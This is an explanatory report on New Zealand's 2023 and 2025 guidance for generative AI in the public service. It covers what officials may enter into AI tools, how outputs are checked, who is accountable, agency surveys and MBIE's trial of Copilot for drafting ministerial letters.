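# New Zealand's guidance on generative AI in the public service

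## Who issued the guidance, and what force it has

In July 2023 the officials who lead digital, data, privacy, procurement and security practice across New Zealand's public service issued joint advice on generative AI (GenAI), which is AI that produces new text, images, code or other content in response to a prompt. In February 2025 one of those officials, the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO), updated and expanded it into the Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service: GenAI. The two documents cover what public servants may enter into a GenAI tool, how they should check the output, and who is responsible for the result. Neither document is law or adds penalties of its own, but an agency that ignores them may still break a statute such as the Privacy Act 2020.

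### The system leaders and their 2023 advice

In New Zealand, certain officials, called system leaders, are each responsible for one function across the whole public service. The GCDO leads on digital government. The Government Chief Privacy Officer (GCPO) supports privacy practice inside government and is separate from the Privacy Commissioner, the independent regulator. In 2023 the GCDO and the GCPO both worked from the Department of Internal Affairs. The contact list on the department's *Digital Investment Office* page places the Government Chief Data Steward at the statistics agency, Stats NZ, and the Government Chief Information Security Officer at the Government Communications Security Bureau.

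The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) owns the general procurement rules, but the contact list in digital.govt.nz's *The intention, audience and scope of this guidance* gave the Government Chief Digital Officer's (GCDO's) address for procurement questions. A note by the law firm Lane Neave, *DIA Guidance on using Generative AI in the Public Sector*, dates the release to 26 July 2023 and attributes the guidance to Internal Affairs, working with Stats NZ and the National Cyber Security Centre.

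In digital.govt.nz's *Initial advice on Generative Artificial Intelligence in the public service* (2023), system leaders called the advice their first collective effort to help agencies try out generative AI. They acted because the technology was arriving whether or not agencies chose it, as vendors were building it into cloud, security and creative products and many public servants were keen to use it. The risks they listed suggest why they acted jointly, since no one system leader could have dealt with all of them. For example, if an analyst pastes a client's file into a free chatbot, the company behind the chatbot can probably see the prompt, which is a security problem. The file describes a person, so it is also a privacy problem, and the agency may have no contract that limits what the company does with the text.

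The leaders wrote the guidance for their counterparts in the same five jobs at each agency, and recommended that those counterparts draw up their agency's policy and standards together. The full document is 13 pages long and sets out the risks with ways to reduce them. A one-page summary, digital.govt.nz's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gives two strong recommendations (both about data), four ordinary ones and ten "do's". An appendix to the full document sorted the products of the time into free and paid. The guidance came early enough that the appendix listed Microsoft Copilot as not yet available in New Zealand.

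### Recommendations, and who decides

The 2023 advice on digital.govt.nz consists of practices the leaders "recommend" or "strongly recommend", and others to consider or avoid. They asked each agency to send the GCPO a copy of its privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of a system's privacy risks, so the GCPO could see where agencies needed support. Approval stayed with the agency's own senior managers.

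The Government Chief Digital Officer's (GCDO's) *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* (2025), published on digital.govt.nz, keeps responsibility with agencies: "Ultimately, agencies are responsible for their use of GenAI systems." The GCDO's companion document, the *Public Service AI Framework*, encourages agencies to align with its direction but states that it is "not binding". Regardless of the guidance, agencies must comply with the laws listed in the framework, including the Privacy Act, the Official Information Act, the Public Records Act and the Human Rights Act.

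The leaders recommended in 2023 that every agency write an AI policy for its staff, but MBIE was free to decide otherwise. The GCDO had developed the 2025 guidance alongside MBIE, which was writing the equivalent for business. *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026) reported from official documents that the ministry dropped work on its own staff policy in March 2026, preferring to manage AI tools through its existing technology oversight.

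One set of rules from the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO), the *Digital investment and procurement principles*, uses stronger language. It says agencies "must adhere" to the GCDO's mandates, standards, policy and guidance, and that GCDO strategy and policy prevail over an agency's own where the two conflict. Read literally, "guidance" includes the GenAI guidance. But the principles concern what agencies invest in and buy, and provide a framework for assessing budget bids. They are most likely to affect an agency that wants money for a new GenAI system, and would have little effect on a public servant who pastes text into a chatbot.

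### Trials instead of a ban

In 2023, the leaders considered "an interim ban, or a halt" on GenAI, but instead encouraged agencies to run cautious trials. They assumed that GenAI would become part of the lives of knowledge workers across the country, and concluded that agencies should begin learning to use it safely.

There were good reasons for a ban, and much of the case for one appears in the leaders' own text. Agencies had limited knowledge of where an outside service stored their prompts or how it used them. GenAI did not yet have a well-understood version of the independent assurance reports that buyers normally rely on for cloud software. The tools produced made-up facts and often insecure code. But a ban would have done little about the GenAI that vendors were adding to products agencies already had. It might also have pushed curious staff towards unapproved tools, a danger the leaders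 raised separately as "shadow IT".

The guidance recommended keeping the first uses of generative AI small. It proposed using sandboxes (test environments cut off from live systems) and lower-risk datasets, and advised against using generative AI for business-critical systems or public-facing channels. Its examples were a human resources adviser checking a job advertisement for bias, a developer asking what an error message means, and an analyst converting a script from one programming language to another.

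The leaders also recommended that agencies block GenAI tools on their networks until they had applied the advice. Unlike a general ban, this let each agency decide when to lift its own block.

### How the GCDO came to lead

The system leaders meant the 2023 text as an interim measure and revised some of its wording that September. In June 2024 Cabinet agreed that New Zealand would adopt AI in accordance with the OECD's AI Principles, which promote trustworthy AI that respects human rights and democratic values. Cabinet also chose what the GCDO's Framework describes as a light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach to regulation. Ministers would add rules only to unlock innovation or deal with acute risks, and would prefer existing mechanisms to a separate AI Act. The guidance stayed advisory partly because Cabinet wanted little new regulation of AI in general.

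Cabinet also noted the role of the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) in speeding up responsible use of AI across public services. The Public Service Commissioner, who heads the public service, had asked the GCDO to lead that use. The GCDO describes the job as setting standards, guiding agencies and working with AI suppliers.

The Public Service AI Framework followed in early 2025. It covers all AI, where the guidance covers only GenAI, and it adapts the OECD's values into five principles:

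- inclusive, sustainable development
- human-centred values
- transparency and explainability
- safety and security
- accountability

Some of these have practical content. Human-centred values, for instance, include public service workers' right to be consulted on changes to their work. Most are too general to settle a particular case, as the critique *The GCDO's PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework* argues. It treats the Framework as a sound strategy that omits how agencies should carry it out. For example, the Framework lists the Official Information Act as a relevant law without explaining how the Act constrains the use of AI. On this reading, the practical instructions have to come from the GenAI guidance.

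Judith Collins, the minister for digitising government, launched that guidance in February 2025. In a statement published by Scoop, she presented it as a way to make uptake of AI safe and responsible. The emphasis had changed since 2023. In *Government releases guidance for the responsible use and adoption of Generative AI*, the lawyers Keats and Maharaj (2025) read the guidance and the Framework together as a clear commitment to more AI in public services.

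The authorship also changed. In 2023 the leaders wrote as "we", and the contact list had a separate line for each function. The 2025 guidance is part of a suite that the GCDO is developing, and it directs all enquiries to the GCDO's team. The GCDO worked with MBIE and Stats NZ to keep their material consistent. The other leaders appear only as "Government system leads", under "Acknowledgements" at the end.

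In September 2025, *Driving down the cost of digital in government*, by the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO), announced that Cabinet had expanded the GCDO's role, putting it in charge of digital investment and procurement decisions for most agencies. On 1 April 2026 the GCDO's functions moved from Internal Affairs to the new Government Digital Delivery Agency, inside the Public Service Commission, but the GCDO title remained (Government Digital Delivery Agency, 2026).

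### What the surveys can show

The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) has surveyed agencies about AI since 2023. The first survey, the *cross-agency survey for artificial intelligence (AI)*, went to 99 organisations, and most respondents said their agency was not using AI or had only begun to experiment. Later surveys counted "use cases", which are particular tasks for which an agency uses AI or plans to.

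| Survey | Organisations reporting | Use cases | Cases per organisation | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 37 | 108 | 2.9 | 15 (14%) |
| 2025 | 70 | 272 | 3.9 | 55 (20%) |
| 2026 | 59 | 545 | 9.2 | 167 (31%) |

The 2024 and 2025 totals come from the Department of Internal Affairs' *AI in the public sector* (2025), and the figure of 37 organisations comes from digital.govt.nz's *2025 cross-agency AI survey* (2025). The total number of cases rose by 150% in a year, but the Government Chief Digital Officer's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* for 2025 went to a wider range of organisations than before, and nearly twice as many replied. Cases per organisation rose by about a third. That comparison is also rough, because the new respondents included bodies outside the core public service and may have differed from the original 37.

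The totals also combine planned uses of AI with actual ones. The GCDO describes the 2024 survey as asking organisations for their ideas for AI use cases, and half of the 272 cases in 2025 were still at the planning and design stage. The totals also don't measure how many people use each tool, because a drafting assistant for a whole ministry and a pilot with five users can each count as one case.

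The 2026 figures are better evidence of growth. In the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, 42 core public service organisations reported 432 cases, up from 207 reported by 44 organisations a year earlier. The count doubled even though slightly fewer organisations responded, but they may not be the same ones. Cases in operation tripled. The agency also reported that barriers such as lack of staff skills had fallen, and partly credited guidance. That is plausible, but this kind of survey cannot separate the effect of guidance from the effects of better tools or of ministers wanting more AI.

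### The Digital Reset Plan and after

Soon after the Government Digital Delivery Agency moved into the Public Service Commission, the Commissioner ordered a three-week review of the agency. The review was released by July 2026, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Sir Brian Roche says digital delivery system needs reset*. In the review, *Delivering Digital Government*, known as the Digital Reset Plan, Littlewood, Gray and Crockett found that the agency "only has paper mandates" and has very limited influence over funding, design and procurement. Other agencies often saw it as a cost manager to work around.

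The reviewers found "AI activity rather than an AI strategy". A few agencies had advanced uses, but these were small in scale and relied on computing power overseas. Only a fifth of the 272 cases in the 2025 survey were in operation, and many duplicated one another. The GCDO's guidance had been public for more than a year when technology vendors told the reviewers that agencies were working out how to use AI alone, without central guidance. Their claim was wrong if taken literally, but they may have meant guidance on AI agents, or on what the government wanted to buy. Either way, the 2025 document had evidently made little impression on them.

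The review was quick and relied heavily on interviews, which it quotes anonymously, so it is better evidence of the agency's reputation than of its performance. Reputation still matters a good deal to an office that works mainly by giving advice. The reviewers compared the agency with Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which also has no statutory powers but has a say in spending approvals across the federal government. They wanted something similar for New Zealand, along with a smaller central body that would keep strategy, standards, assurance and strategic procurement and hand delivery to other agencies. Their draft scope includes consequences for not complying with standards for core digital functions such as data exchange. For AI, it includes expert advice and leadership on strategy and ethics, which would leave the GenAI guidance about as binding as before.

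In November 2026 the Commission proposed job cuts. Its permanent roles could fall from 158 to 113, and its work would shift from delivering services to giving advice and guidance, according to the Public Service Association, a union whose figures appear in NEWS WIRE's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third* (2026).

The GenAI guidance has barely changed since February 2025. By July 2026 the web text of the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Overview* had received only small edits and a new contact address. On 28 November 2026 the news list on digital.govt.nz included new AI training in August and a statement of procurement roles in November, but no new edition of the guidance. By then agencies were reporting agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, as the third most common kind of AI they used.

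## What information may be put into a GenAI tool

In 2023 the system leaders set four limits on what public servants should enter into a GenAI tool. In order of strictness, the July text on digital.govt.nz advises them to:

1. Enter nothing classified SENSITIVE or above into any GenAI tool.
2. Enter no personal information into a tool outside the agency's own environment.
3. Enter personal information into a tool inside that environment only if non-personal or synthetic (invented) data will not do, and only after addressing all potential harms.
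4. Avoid entering anything the agency would withhold under the Official Information Act (OIA), the 1982 law that lets people request government information.

SENSITIVE is a government security classification for material whose compromise could, for example, endanger someone's safety. The leaders "strongly" recommended the limits on SENSITIVE data and on external tools. The limit on internal tools was an ordinary recommendation, but its conditions are demanding, since few agencies could show that they had addressed "all potential harms". The OIA limit was the loosest. The leaders headed it "avoid" but asked agencies only to "take care" in the explanation underneath.

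### Where a prompt goes

The main reason for these limits is that a prompt to an outside chatbot goes to the company that runs it. Suppose a caseworker pastes in a letter about a client's debts and asks for a summary. The company may keep the letter even if the caseworker deletes the conversation, and anyone who broke into the company's systems could then read it. The company may also train a later model on the letter, and that model could reproduce parts of it for another user. In the 2025 guidance on digital.govt.nz, the GCDO warns that some applications train on what users enter without letting them opt out, and that users often cannot have their data deleted.

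This risk is smaller when the agency controls the tool, so the leaders treated personal information differently inside and outside the agency's environment. They made no such exception for SENSITIVE data, because they thought a leak could be "catastrophic" for society, the economy and public services.

### What the SENSITIVE ceiling leaves open

The ban on SENSITIVE data does not cover material marked IN-CONFIDENCE, the level immediately below, but the other limits apply to most of that material. If an IN-CONFIDENCE file describes a client, the limits on personal information apply. A file with a company's tender price or a lawyer's advice may contain no personal information, but public servants should still avoid entering such material because the OIA has grounds for withholding commercial and legally privileged information.

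This protection is weaker than a ban because a public servant using a GenAI tool has to predict whether the agency would withhold the information if someone requested it. A stronger public interest in release overrides many of the OIA's withholding grounds, and an agency normally weighs the two only when it receives a request.

The OIA limit also conflicted with the leaders' suggestion that policy analysts use GenAI for impact analysis while developing policy. The OIA lets agencies withhold some advice that ministers are still considering, and the limit applied to both internal and external tools. An analyst who followed the limit closely would have had little unpublished material to work with.

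### Blocking, unapproved tools and opting out

An agency cannot enforce these limits on tools it does not know about, so the leaders advised agencies not to permit shadow IT. For example, a team might sign up for an online transcription service and upload recordings of its meetings. The agency would have no contract with the provider and no record of what the team uploaded.

This is one reason for the temporary block that the leaders recommended. But a block only works on the agency's own network, so a public servant can still photograph a document and upload it from a personal phone.

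The leaders also warned that free tools might have weaker privacy and security controls than paid ones, and that someone might use the data for unauthorised purposes. Their appendix listed ChatGPT and Google Bard as free, and Slack GPT and Google's Duet AI as paid. But they added that paid tools carried risks too. Price is only a rough guide to how much control an agency has over its data, because an employee's paid subscription may give the agency no more control than a free account would.

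Some tools let users opt out of having their data retained for training, and the leaders advised agencies to opt out where possible. Opting out makes it less likely that a prompt will be used to train a model, but the company that provides the tool still receives the prompt.

### The September 2023 revision

The leaders' advice also appeared as a web page, Digital.govt.nz's *Managing the risks of GenAI to the public service* (2023), last updated on 11 September 2023. The four input limits did not change. But in the revised document on digital.govt.nz, which still has "July 2023" on its cover, the leaders replaced a warning about "open-source AI" with one about "publicly available AI", without giving a reason.

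The two terms overlap only in part. Open-source software has code that anyone may inspect and reuse. An agency can run an open-source model on its own computers without sending its prompts to anyone else. ChatGPT is not open source, and its prompts go to an outside company. The July warning therefore applied to the agency's own model but not to ChatGPT. The September warning applies to ChatGPT and includes the earlier concern about software built by communities of developers as one example of the problem.

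The revision also came closer to defining an external tool. In July the leaders had written of tools "external to your environment" and "outside your network", without explaining how this applied to cloud software, which an agency pays for but a vendor runs. In September they wrote that publicly available tools are outside an agency's environment, and described these as third-party tools that agencies may not have assessed to government standards, or that are not covered by a contract made through government procurement. This description depends on assessment and contracts, not on where the servers are. An agency could plausibly treat a cloud assistant such as Microsoft Copilot as internal if it had assessed the product and signed a suitable contract.

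### Public and enterprise tools in the 2025 guidance

The GCDO's 2025 input rules centre on a similar distinction, between public and enterprise AI. Public AI means systems that anyone can use, often through a website, and whose users do not control the setup, data or limits. Enterprise AI means systems created and used within one organisation, which can closely manage their setup and data. Both can use open or proprietary models. The guidance no longer sorts tools into free and paid, and by its definitions a paid personal chatbot account would still be a public tool.

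The main test for public tools is that government information must already be public, or be acceptable to make public, before anyone enters it. For example, a published report could be entered but an unannounced budget proposal could not. This test is easier to apply than the 2023 limits. The GCDO also advises agencies to keep "sensitive or classified information" out of public tools, which directly covers IN-CONFIDENCE material.

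The GCDO points out elsewhere in the guidance that details that identify nobody on their own can identify someone when combined over time. An official who applies the test to each prompt separately could miss this risk.

For enterprise tools, the GCDO relies more on controls around the system. Agencies should certify and accredit all GenAI systems before making them available to staff, as the New Zealand Information Security Manual (NZISM) advises. Certification should confirm that security controls work, including monitoring that can identify misuse. Vendors keep adding GenAI to existing products, so agencies should also test new versions before rolling them out, and their contracts should require advance notice of material changes. The GCDO recommends continuously monitoring for unapproved tools and blocking them as needed. In 2023 the leaders proposed a block that would end once the agency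 had applied their advice.

An enterprise tool may also read documents that nobody has pasted into it. In one of the GCDO's scenarios, an agency tests a chatbot for the public and discovers that a misconfiguration lets the chatbot retrieve and share privileged information. A rule about what staff may enter would not have helped, because no one had entered the information. The agency could fix the fault quickly because it had already labelled its documents by sensitivity and used the labels to limit the chatbot's responses.

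### Personal information in public tools

The 2025 guidance is inconsistent about entering personal information into public tools. In the main text, the GCDO twice asks agencies to do a robust risk assessment when they consider entering it, which implies that they may sometimes go ahead. But in the scenario that follows, an official who wants help with a report learns that they "must not" enter any personal information into the public tool, and asks it to suggest a framework for the report instead.

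There are ways to reconcile the two. The official in the scenario has checked the agency's policy and asked its responsible official, so the ban may be the agency's own rule, stricter than the GCDO's minimum. The publication test also rules out most personal information, since an agency could rarely publish a client's details. The two still differ on personal information that is already public. For example, a risk assessment might allow an official to enter a minister's official biography, but the ban in the scenario would not.

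Still, a busy reader could reach either answer, and the 2023 advice was clearer. Agencies also have to consider the Privacy Commissioner's separate condition on what the provider keeps or discloses, one of the seven expectations covered in Newshub's *Privacy Commissioner says groups should be 'clear and upfront' about AI content* (2023).

For enterprise tools, the GCDO dropped the 2023 conditions about synthetic data and potential harms but still advises carrying out a privacy impact assessment (PIA).

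### What happened to the SENSITIVE ceiling

The GCDO's 2025 guidance does not repeat the 2023 ban on entering SENSITIVE data into any GenAI tool. The classification does not appear in the full guidance, its glossary or the A3 summary on digital.govt.nz. The summary refers agencies to existing obligations, such as the NZISM and the Public Records Act, under the heading "Usual Rules Apply". The advice against entering "sensitive or classified information" covers only public tools.

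In one scenario, an official uses an enterprise system to help write a report, knowing that the agency has good information management "to handle sensitive data". This is weak evidence that the GCDO meant to allow data classified SENSITIVE in enterprise tools, because "sensitive" in lower case may have its everyday meaning.

The 2025 guidance is most naturally read as replacing the interim advice's ban with a limit set by accreditation, so that an agency may enter any information it has accredited the tool to hold. This gives agencies more freedom, but makes their security staff responsible for a judgement that the system leaders previously made for everyone. A cautious agency could argue that the ban still applies, because the GCDO describes the guidance as an update and expansion of the interim advice.

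| Information | 2023: external tool | 2023: internal tool | 2025: public tool | 2025: enterprise tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENSITIVE or above | Do not enter | Do not enter | Do not enter | No stated ceiling; accreditation required |
| Personal information | Do not enter | Only if both conditions hold | Text: assess the risk. Scenario: do not enter | Carry out a PIA |
| Information the OIA would let the agency withhold | Avoid | Avoid | Do not enter unless acceptable to publish | No specific limit |

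### Drafting an OIA response

The change matters a lot for OIA requests, because the files often contain information that the limits protect. Suppose someone asks an agency for its papers on a grant to a small business. The file includes the owner's phone number, the firm's prices, legal advice and some letters that the agency can release. An official wants GenAI to mark what to withhold and then draft the reply.

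Under the 2023 advice, the official should not put this file into an outside chatbot, because it contains the owner's details. Using an internal tool would be only slightly better. The official could reasonably argue that synthetic data would not work, since an invented file cannot show where the real phone number is, but the agency would also have to address all potential harms. The OIA limit would still apply, and a tool cannot find the passages to withhold unless someone enters them. The safe course would be to redact the file by hand, give the tool only the pages fit for release and ask it to draft a letter. If part of the file were SENSITIVE, the official could not put that part into any tool.

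The 2025 guidance leads to much the same result with a public tool. The official can ask for a template at any time, and can enter the redacted pages once the agency has decided to release them. The official should delete the withheld words rather than cover them with black boxes, since the tool may be able to read the text underneath.

The official can enter the whole file into an enterprise tool, as long as the agency has accredited the tool for that information and assessed the privacy risks. The GCDO lists help with OIA requests among the opportunities for GenAI. In 2023 the leaders had advised against entering the information needed for this.

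Agencies have a financial reason to want this help. Newstalk ZB's *Constitutional law expert says AI could work for 'simple questions'* (2026) reports that they spent $183.6 million answering information requests in 2024/25 and faced calls to use AI for the work. Microsoft's *Optimising Official Information Management with AI* (2025) had already announced that local and central government agencies were using its AI and low-code tools to manage requests, and claimed "exponentially" better efficiency and accuracy. The announcement is reasonable evidence that agencies had adopted the tools, but because Microsoft sells them, it is poor evidence of how accurate they are.

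In October 2026, Chief Ombudsman John Allen said AI could help prepare "a first cut" of a response to an official information request, especially by identifying relevant information and proposing redactions (Office of the Ombudsman, *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information*, 2026). His office investigates complaints about how agencies handle these requests. Ministers and agencies remain accountable for the decision, whatever technology they use. AI was also adding to their work, as agencies had told the Ombudsman that many more people were using it to write requests. Central agencies, excluding Police and Defence, had completed over 87,000 requests in the previous financial year.

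The Ombudsman accepts the use of AI for redactions, but that does not make a public chatbot suitable for the grant file. Even with an enterprise tool, the official has to check every proposed redaction. If the tool misses the owner's phone number and the official does not notice, the agency will send the number to the requester and may never get it back. Reviewers do not always look closely. Pennington reported that when seven people at MBIE tried Copilot for drafting ministerial correspondence in March 2026, most accepted the first draft or made only minor edits.

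## Checking outputs and deciding who is accountable

In the 2023 advice on digital.govt.nz, the system leaders asked agencies to validate every GenAI output before using it, because the tools can "hallucinate", or produce false statements that look convincing. They also asked agencies to check outputs for discrimination against groups such as women, ethnic minorities, older people and disabled people. For example, a job advertisement could describe the role correctly but still put off older applicants.

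Bias is harder to check than accuracy because it often shows only across many outputs. If a tool writes slightly colder letters to people with Māori names, an official who reads one letter will probably not notice. The leaders recommended checking regularly for bias and testing whether a tool was accurate and fair for New Zealanders, but they set no method or pass mark. Some of their other advice, such as cleaning the data used to train a model, was of little use to an agency that had bought a ready-made chatbot.

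The leaders advised against putting generated code into live systems without "robust review". They also advised keeping GenAI out of business-critical systems and public-facing channels, for a similar reason. A chatbot's answer, unlike a draft letter, reaches the public before an official can read and correct it.

### Public chatbots and fuller checks in 2025

The GCDO did not repeat that advice in its 2025 guidance on digital.govt.nz, which lists chatbots for the public among the opportunities. In one scenario, a woman with a vision impairment uses a government chatbot to sort out a problem one evening without phoning or visiting an office. The chatbot works for her because the agency designed it with disabled people and tested it with screen reader users.

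An agency that runs a public chatbot has to check the system instead of each answer. The GCDO recommends testing it on a range of prompts before release, monitoring it afterwards and giving higher-risk uses more oversight. The GCDO is also piloting a search assistant for government information, according to the New Zealand government's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027*.

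For written work, the 2025 guidance explains the checks in more detail than the interim advice did. In one scenario, an official uses GenAI to learn about an unfamiliar policy topic. The official should:

- check that the cited sources are legitimate and appropriate
- compare the information with credible sources, and with experts or relevant communities
- tell a manager about the use of GenAI
- publish nothing until someone has verified and approved it
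- disclose that GenAI produced the material and that people can challenge it

Checking citations is useful because a model can invent a report, or cite a real one that does not support the claim. But an official who is new to a topic is unlikely to notice what an answer leaves out, so the advice to ask an expert probably matters more. The GCDO also suggests telling the tool to answer "I do not know" when it is unsure. This may prevent some errors, but a model can also be wrong without any sign of doubt.

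In the scenario with the highest stakes, an official uses GenAI to find information for deciding whom to prioritise for support. The checks are fairly loose, since the official should consult an expert "and/or" members of the affected community. An agency could therefore follow the guidance without speaking to anyone whose support depends on the decision.

### Te Tiriti and Māori data

The 2023 advice had a section on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between the Crown and Māori. The leaders strongly recommended working with Te Tiriti partners wherever GenAI used Māori data or could affect Māori interests. Agencies were to consider whether the data was tapu (sacred or restricted) or noa (unrestricted), and might share decisions with Māori or support Māori-led approaches. The leaders acknowledged that Māori views on government use of GenAI varied, and warned that Māori communities could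 face a higher risk of bias.

The GCDO kept most of this advice in 2025 and explained that some of the bias arises because many language models draw on material from outside New Zealand that does not reflect a Māori world view. The guidance recommends involving iwi (tribes) in managing and developing GenAI, partly because they may recognise errors that agency staff would miss.

The guidance also covers Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about them. In one scenario, an official wants to use a public tool to prepare a presentation on Māori populations. The official should find out whether the material is Māori data, read the tool's terms on privacy and training, and consider not using the tool if still unsure. This check can protect information that privacy rules may miss. For example, an iwi's record of its burial sites may identify no living person, but the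 iwi could still object to an overseas company storing it.

However, *The GCDO's PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework* points out that the 2025 guidance does not mention Te Tiriti by name. The Crown's obligations still apply, and the GCDO's Framework refers to them. But an official who read only the guidance could mistake engagement with Māori for ordinary good practice, like consulting any other affected community.

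In March 2026 the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) issued a template for agencies to adapt, the *Use of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which commits an agency to using AI consistently with the Crown's Treaty obligations. The GCDO's capacity for this work may shrink. News Wire reported that the November restructuring proposal would remove the digital agency's Māori Digital and Crown relationships unit and spread its work across the Public Service Commission.

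### Policies, responsible officials and registers

In 2023, the leaders asked for an agency policy, senior approval and "accountable humans" with the authority and skills to decide what to do with GenAI outputs. Both authority and skills matter because an analyst who spots a faulty output may lack the power to stop its use, and a senior manager may have that power but miss the fault.

The 2025 guidance adds a responsible senior official, who could be the agency's chief digital, risk or data officer. This person sets the agency's rules, manages risk, works with the GCDO and involves iwi Māori. Staff who use GenAI remain responsible for their own decisions. The same official leads the adoption of GenAI and manages its risks, which is a weakness because they may be reluctant to stop a project they have promoted.

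The GCDO also strongly recommends that agencies publish a register of all their GenAI use, with exceptions for cases such as classified work. It does not make clear how detailed the register should be. In one scenario, an official adds an entry after asking a chatbot to suggest a framework for a report. A register kept that way would soon fill with minor entries. Elsewhere, the GCDO suggests describing whole projects, giving the type of AI, its purpose, its stage and who uses it.

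The Institute of Directors' *The next phase of public sector AI* has a more workable version. It recommends that agencies above a certain size consider publishing a register by the end of 2026, listing each AI system with its senior owner, risk tier and assurance status.

The template from the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) turns much of the guidance into rules for staff. It requires someone with appropriate authority and capability to review and approve every output, and it requires staff to label products in which AI played a material part. But agencies do not have to adopt the template. The GCDO's *About the AI Toolkit* describes the toolkit that contains it as "not mandatory".

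Australia has gone further, with a policy that has bound most federal agencies since December 2025. Its newer AI Review Committee gives only non-binding advice on high-risk uses, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee* (2026).

### The assurance model and the expert panel

When the GCDO published the guidance in February 2025, it promised further scrutiny through an expert advisory panel and an assurance regime, a standard way to test whether an agency's AI and its controls work as intended.

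The Department of Internal Affairs' *Government Chief Digital Officer appoints AI Expert Advisory Panel* (2025) dates the panel's appointment to 30 June 2025. Michael Witbrock, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, chairs it, and its members include the Māori AI researcher Te Taka Keegan and the privacy consultant Frith Tweedie. According to the Government Chief Digital Officer's *GCDO appoints AI panel to guide responsible AI use in public service*, the GCDO sets the panel's direction and may ask members to review an agency's AI work. The panel is advisory, so it cannot stop a project.

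The assurance model was still unfinished in the first half of 2026. The Policy Hub, a group at Victoria University of Wellington, had advised the GCDO on the model's scope and was still helping to develop it, according to the Policy Hub's *Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2026 the GCDO's toolkit contained only the policy template and guidance on keeping records. The work programme to 2027 includes creating the model and standard safety certification. In the meantime, agencies following the guidance do their own risk assessments, so how thoroughly a system is tested depends largely on the agency that wants to use it.

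### MBIE's Copilot trial

The March 2026 trial that MBIE ran with Victoria University is a useful test of human review because ministerial letters are routine work but errors in them can embarrass a minister. Templer and Jackson report in *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes* that the team tested three ways of prompting Copilot on 30 cases and chose the best. Seven people then used it to draft replies to simple, moderate and difficult letters. Four of them had supporting material, such as earlier letters and policy documents, and three did not.

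Experts and managers scored each draft out of 30 for quality, relevance, accuracy, tone, policy alignment and completeness. The individual scores give these averages:

| Drafters | Simple letters | Moderate letters | Difficult letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| With supporting material | 28.3 | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| Without supporting material | 18.0 | 24.3 | 23.3 |

Supporting material made the most difference to simple letters, perhaps because many ask questions the ministry has already answered. When drafts of simple or moderate letters used this material, the team judged all of them ready for sign-off. It also reported that drafting was "anecdotally" four to ten times faster. With so few participants, one person could shift an average substantially. Everyone used Copilot, so the scores do not compare its drafts with those staff would have written alone.

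Pennington reported the errors from the assessment report, which MBIE released under the OIA. Some drafts covered matters outside the minister's portfolio, and others had the wrong tone or unfilled placeholders. Copilot also produced what the report called "hallucination-by-generalisation". Templer and Jackson add that it was good at sympathy but less good at saying "no", which is a serious flaw in a tool for answering requests to a minister.

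The assessment report warned that the participants' readiness to accept first drafts increased the risk of hallucination or "policy drift", but said the ministry's "current robust human review step" minimised it. That may be right, since a ministerial letter normally passes through several people. But the scores measured the quality of the drafts, not how many errors the later reviewers caught. The first people to check the drafts had changed little in them, so the ministry was relying heavily on those later reviewers.

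The study's proposals would rely more on those later checks. Templer and Jackson recommend a mandatory sign-off for every AI-drafted letter, with a checklist for accuracy, policy, tone and scope. They also want fewer people in the process, with non-experts drafting replies and a subject expert signing them off. An expert who receives polished drafts all day may start to approve them as readily as the trial's participants did.

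Staff also worried that analysts would lose a way of learning the work, which could leave the ministry with fewer people able to review drafts well. Partly for this reason, the assessment report recommended that new staff not use AI for their first six months.

Officials at MBIE were already using Copilot widely for these letters before the trial, but interviews showed no clear expectation about when to tell ministers or the public. The 2025 guidance, which called for agencies to be open about their AI use, had by then been in place for more than a year.

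MBIE is extending Copilot-assisted drafting to more portfolios, according to Templer and Jackson. It is also working with the Government Digital Delivery Agency on AI agents that would handle ministerial letters from start to finish. Tests are due from November 2026. The study suggested trying agents on briefings and Cabinet papers later. MBIE told Pennington that the recommendations were not its own, and did not say whether it had accepted them.

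### The abandoned policy

MBIE dropped its AI policy in the same month as the trial. An internal AI Council had asked for the policy around May 2025, and a working group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, drafted it. Consultation over the summer drew almost 90 submissions. Staff and the union raised concerns about risk assessment, approvals, training, and the draft's failure to consider Māori data sovereignty and Te Tiriti.

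The ministry preferred to use its existing technology oversight, saying it wanted to "normalise" AI. This approach has some merit, because a separate policy can duplicate rules on privacy, security and records, and staff may read none of them. MBIE also had some AI rules already. In a 2025 reply to an information request, it said it had given staff guidance on Copilot Chat, drafted in line with its IT Acceptable Use Policy.

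But general technology rules are unlikely to cover everything staff had asked about, such as who approves a new use of AI or when to involve Māori. The ministry did not tell staff it had abandoned the policy. The Public Service Association, which had commented on the draft in January, told Pennington in December that it had "heard nothing since". Its national secretary, Fleur Fitzsimons, said nobody had told the union about the trial either, and argued that a chatbot could not "pick up the slack" after thousands of experienced public servants had gone.

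In May 2026 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced that the government would cut 8,700 public sector jobs, equal to about 13% of the core workforce of 64,500 earlier that year. RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) examined 16 official documents and found that the plan depended on much greater use of AI. If agencies produce more AI drafts with fewer experienced staff, each reviewer will have less time per draft. The cuts could therefore weaken human review, the safeguard that the MBIE study relied on.

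### The right to reasons

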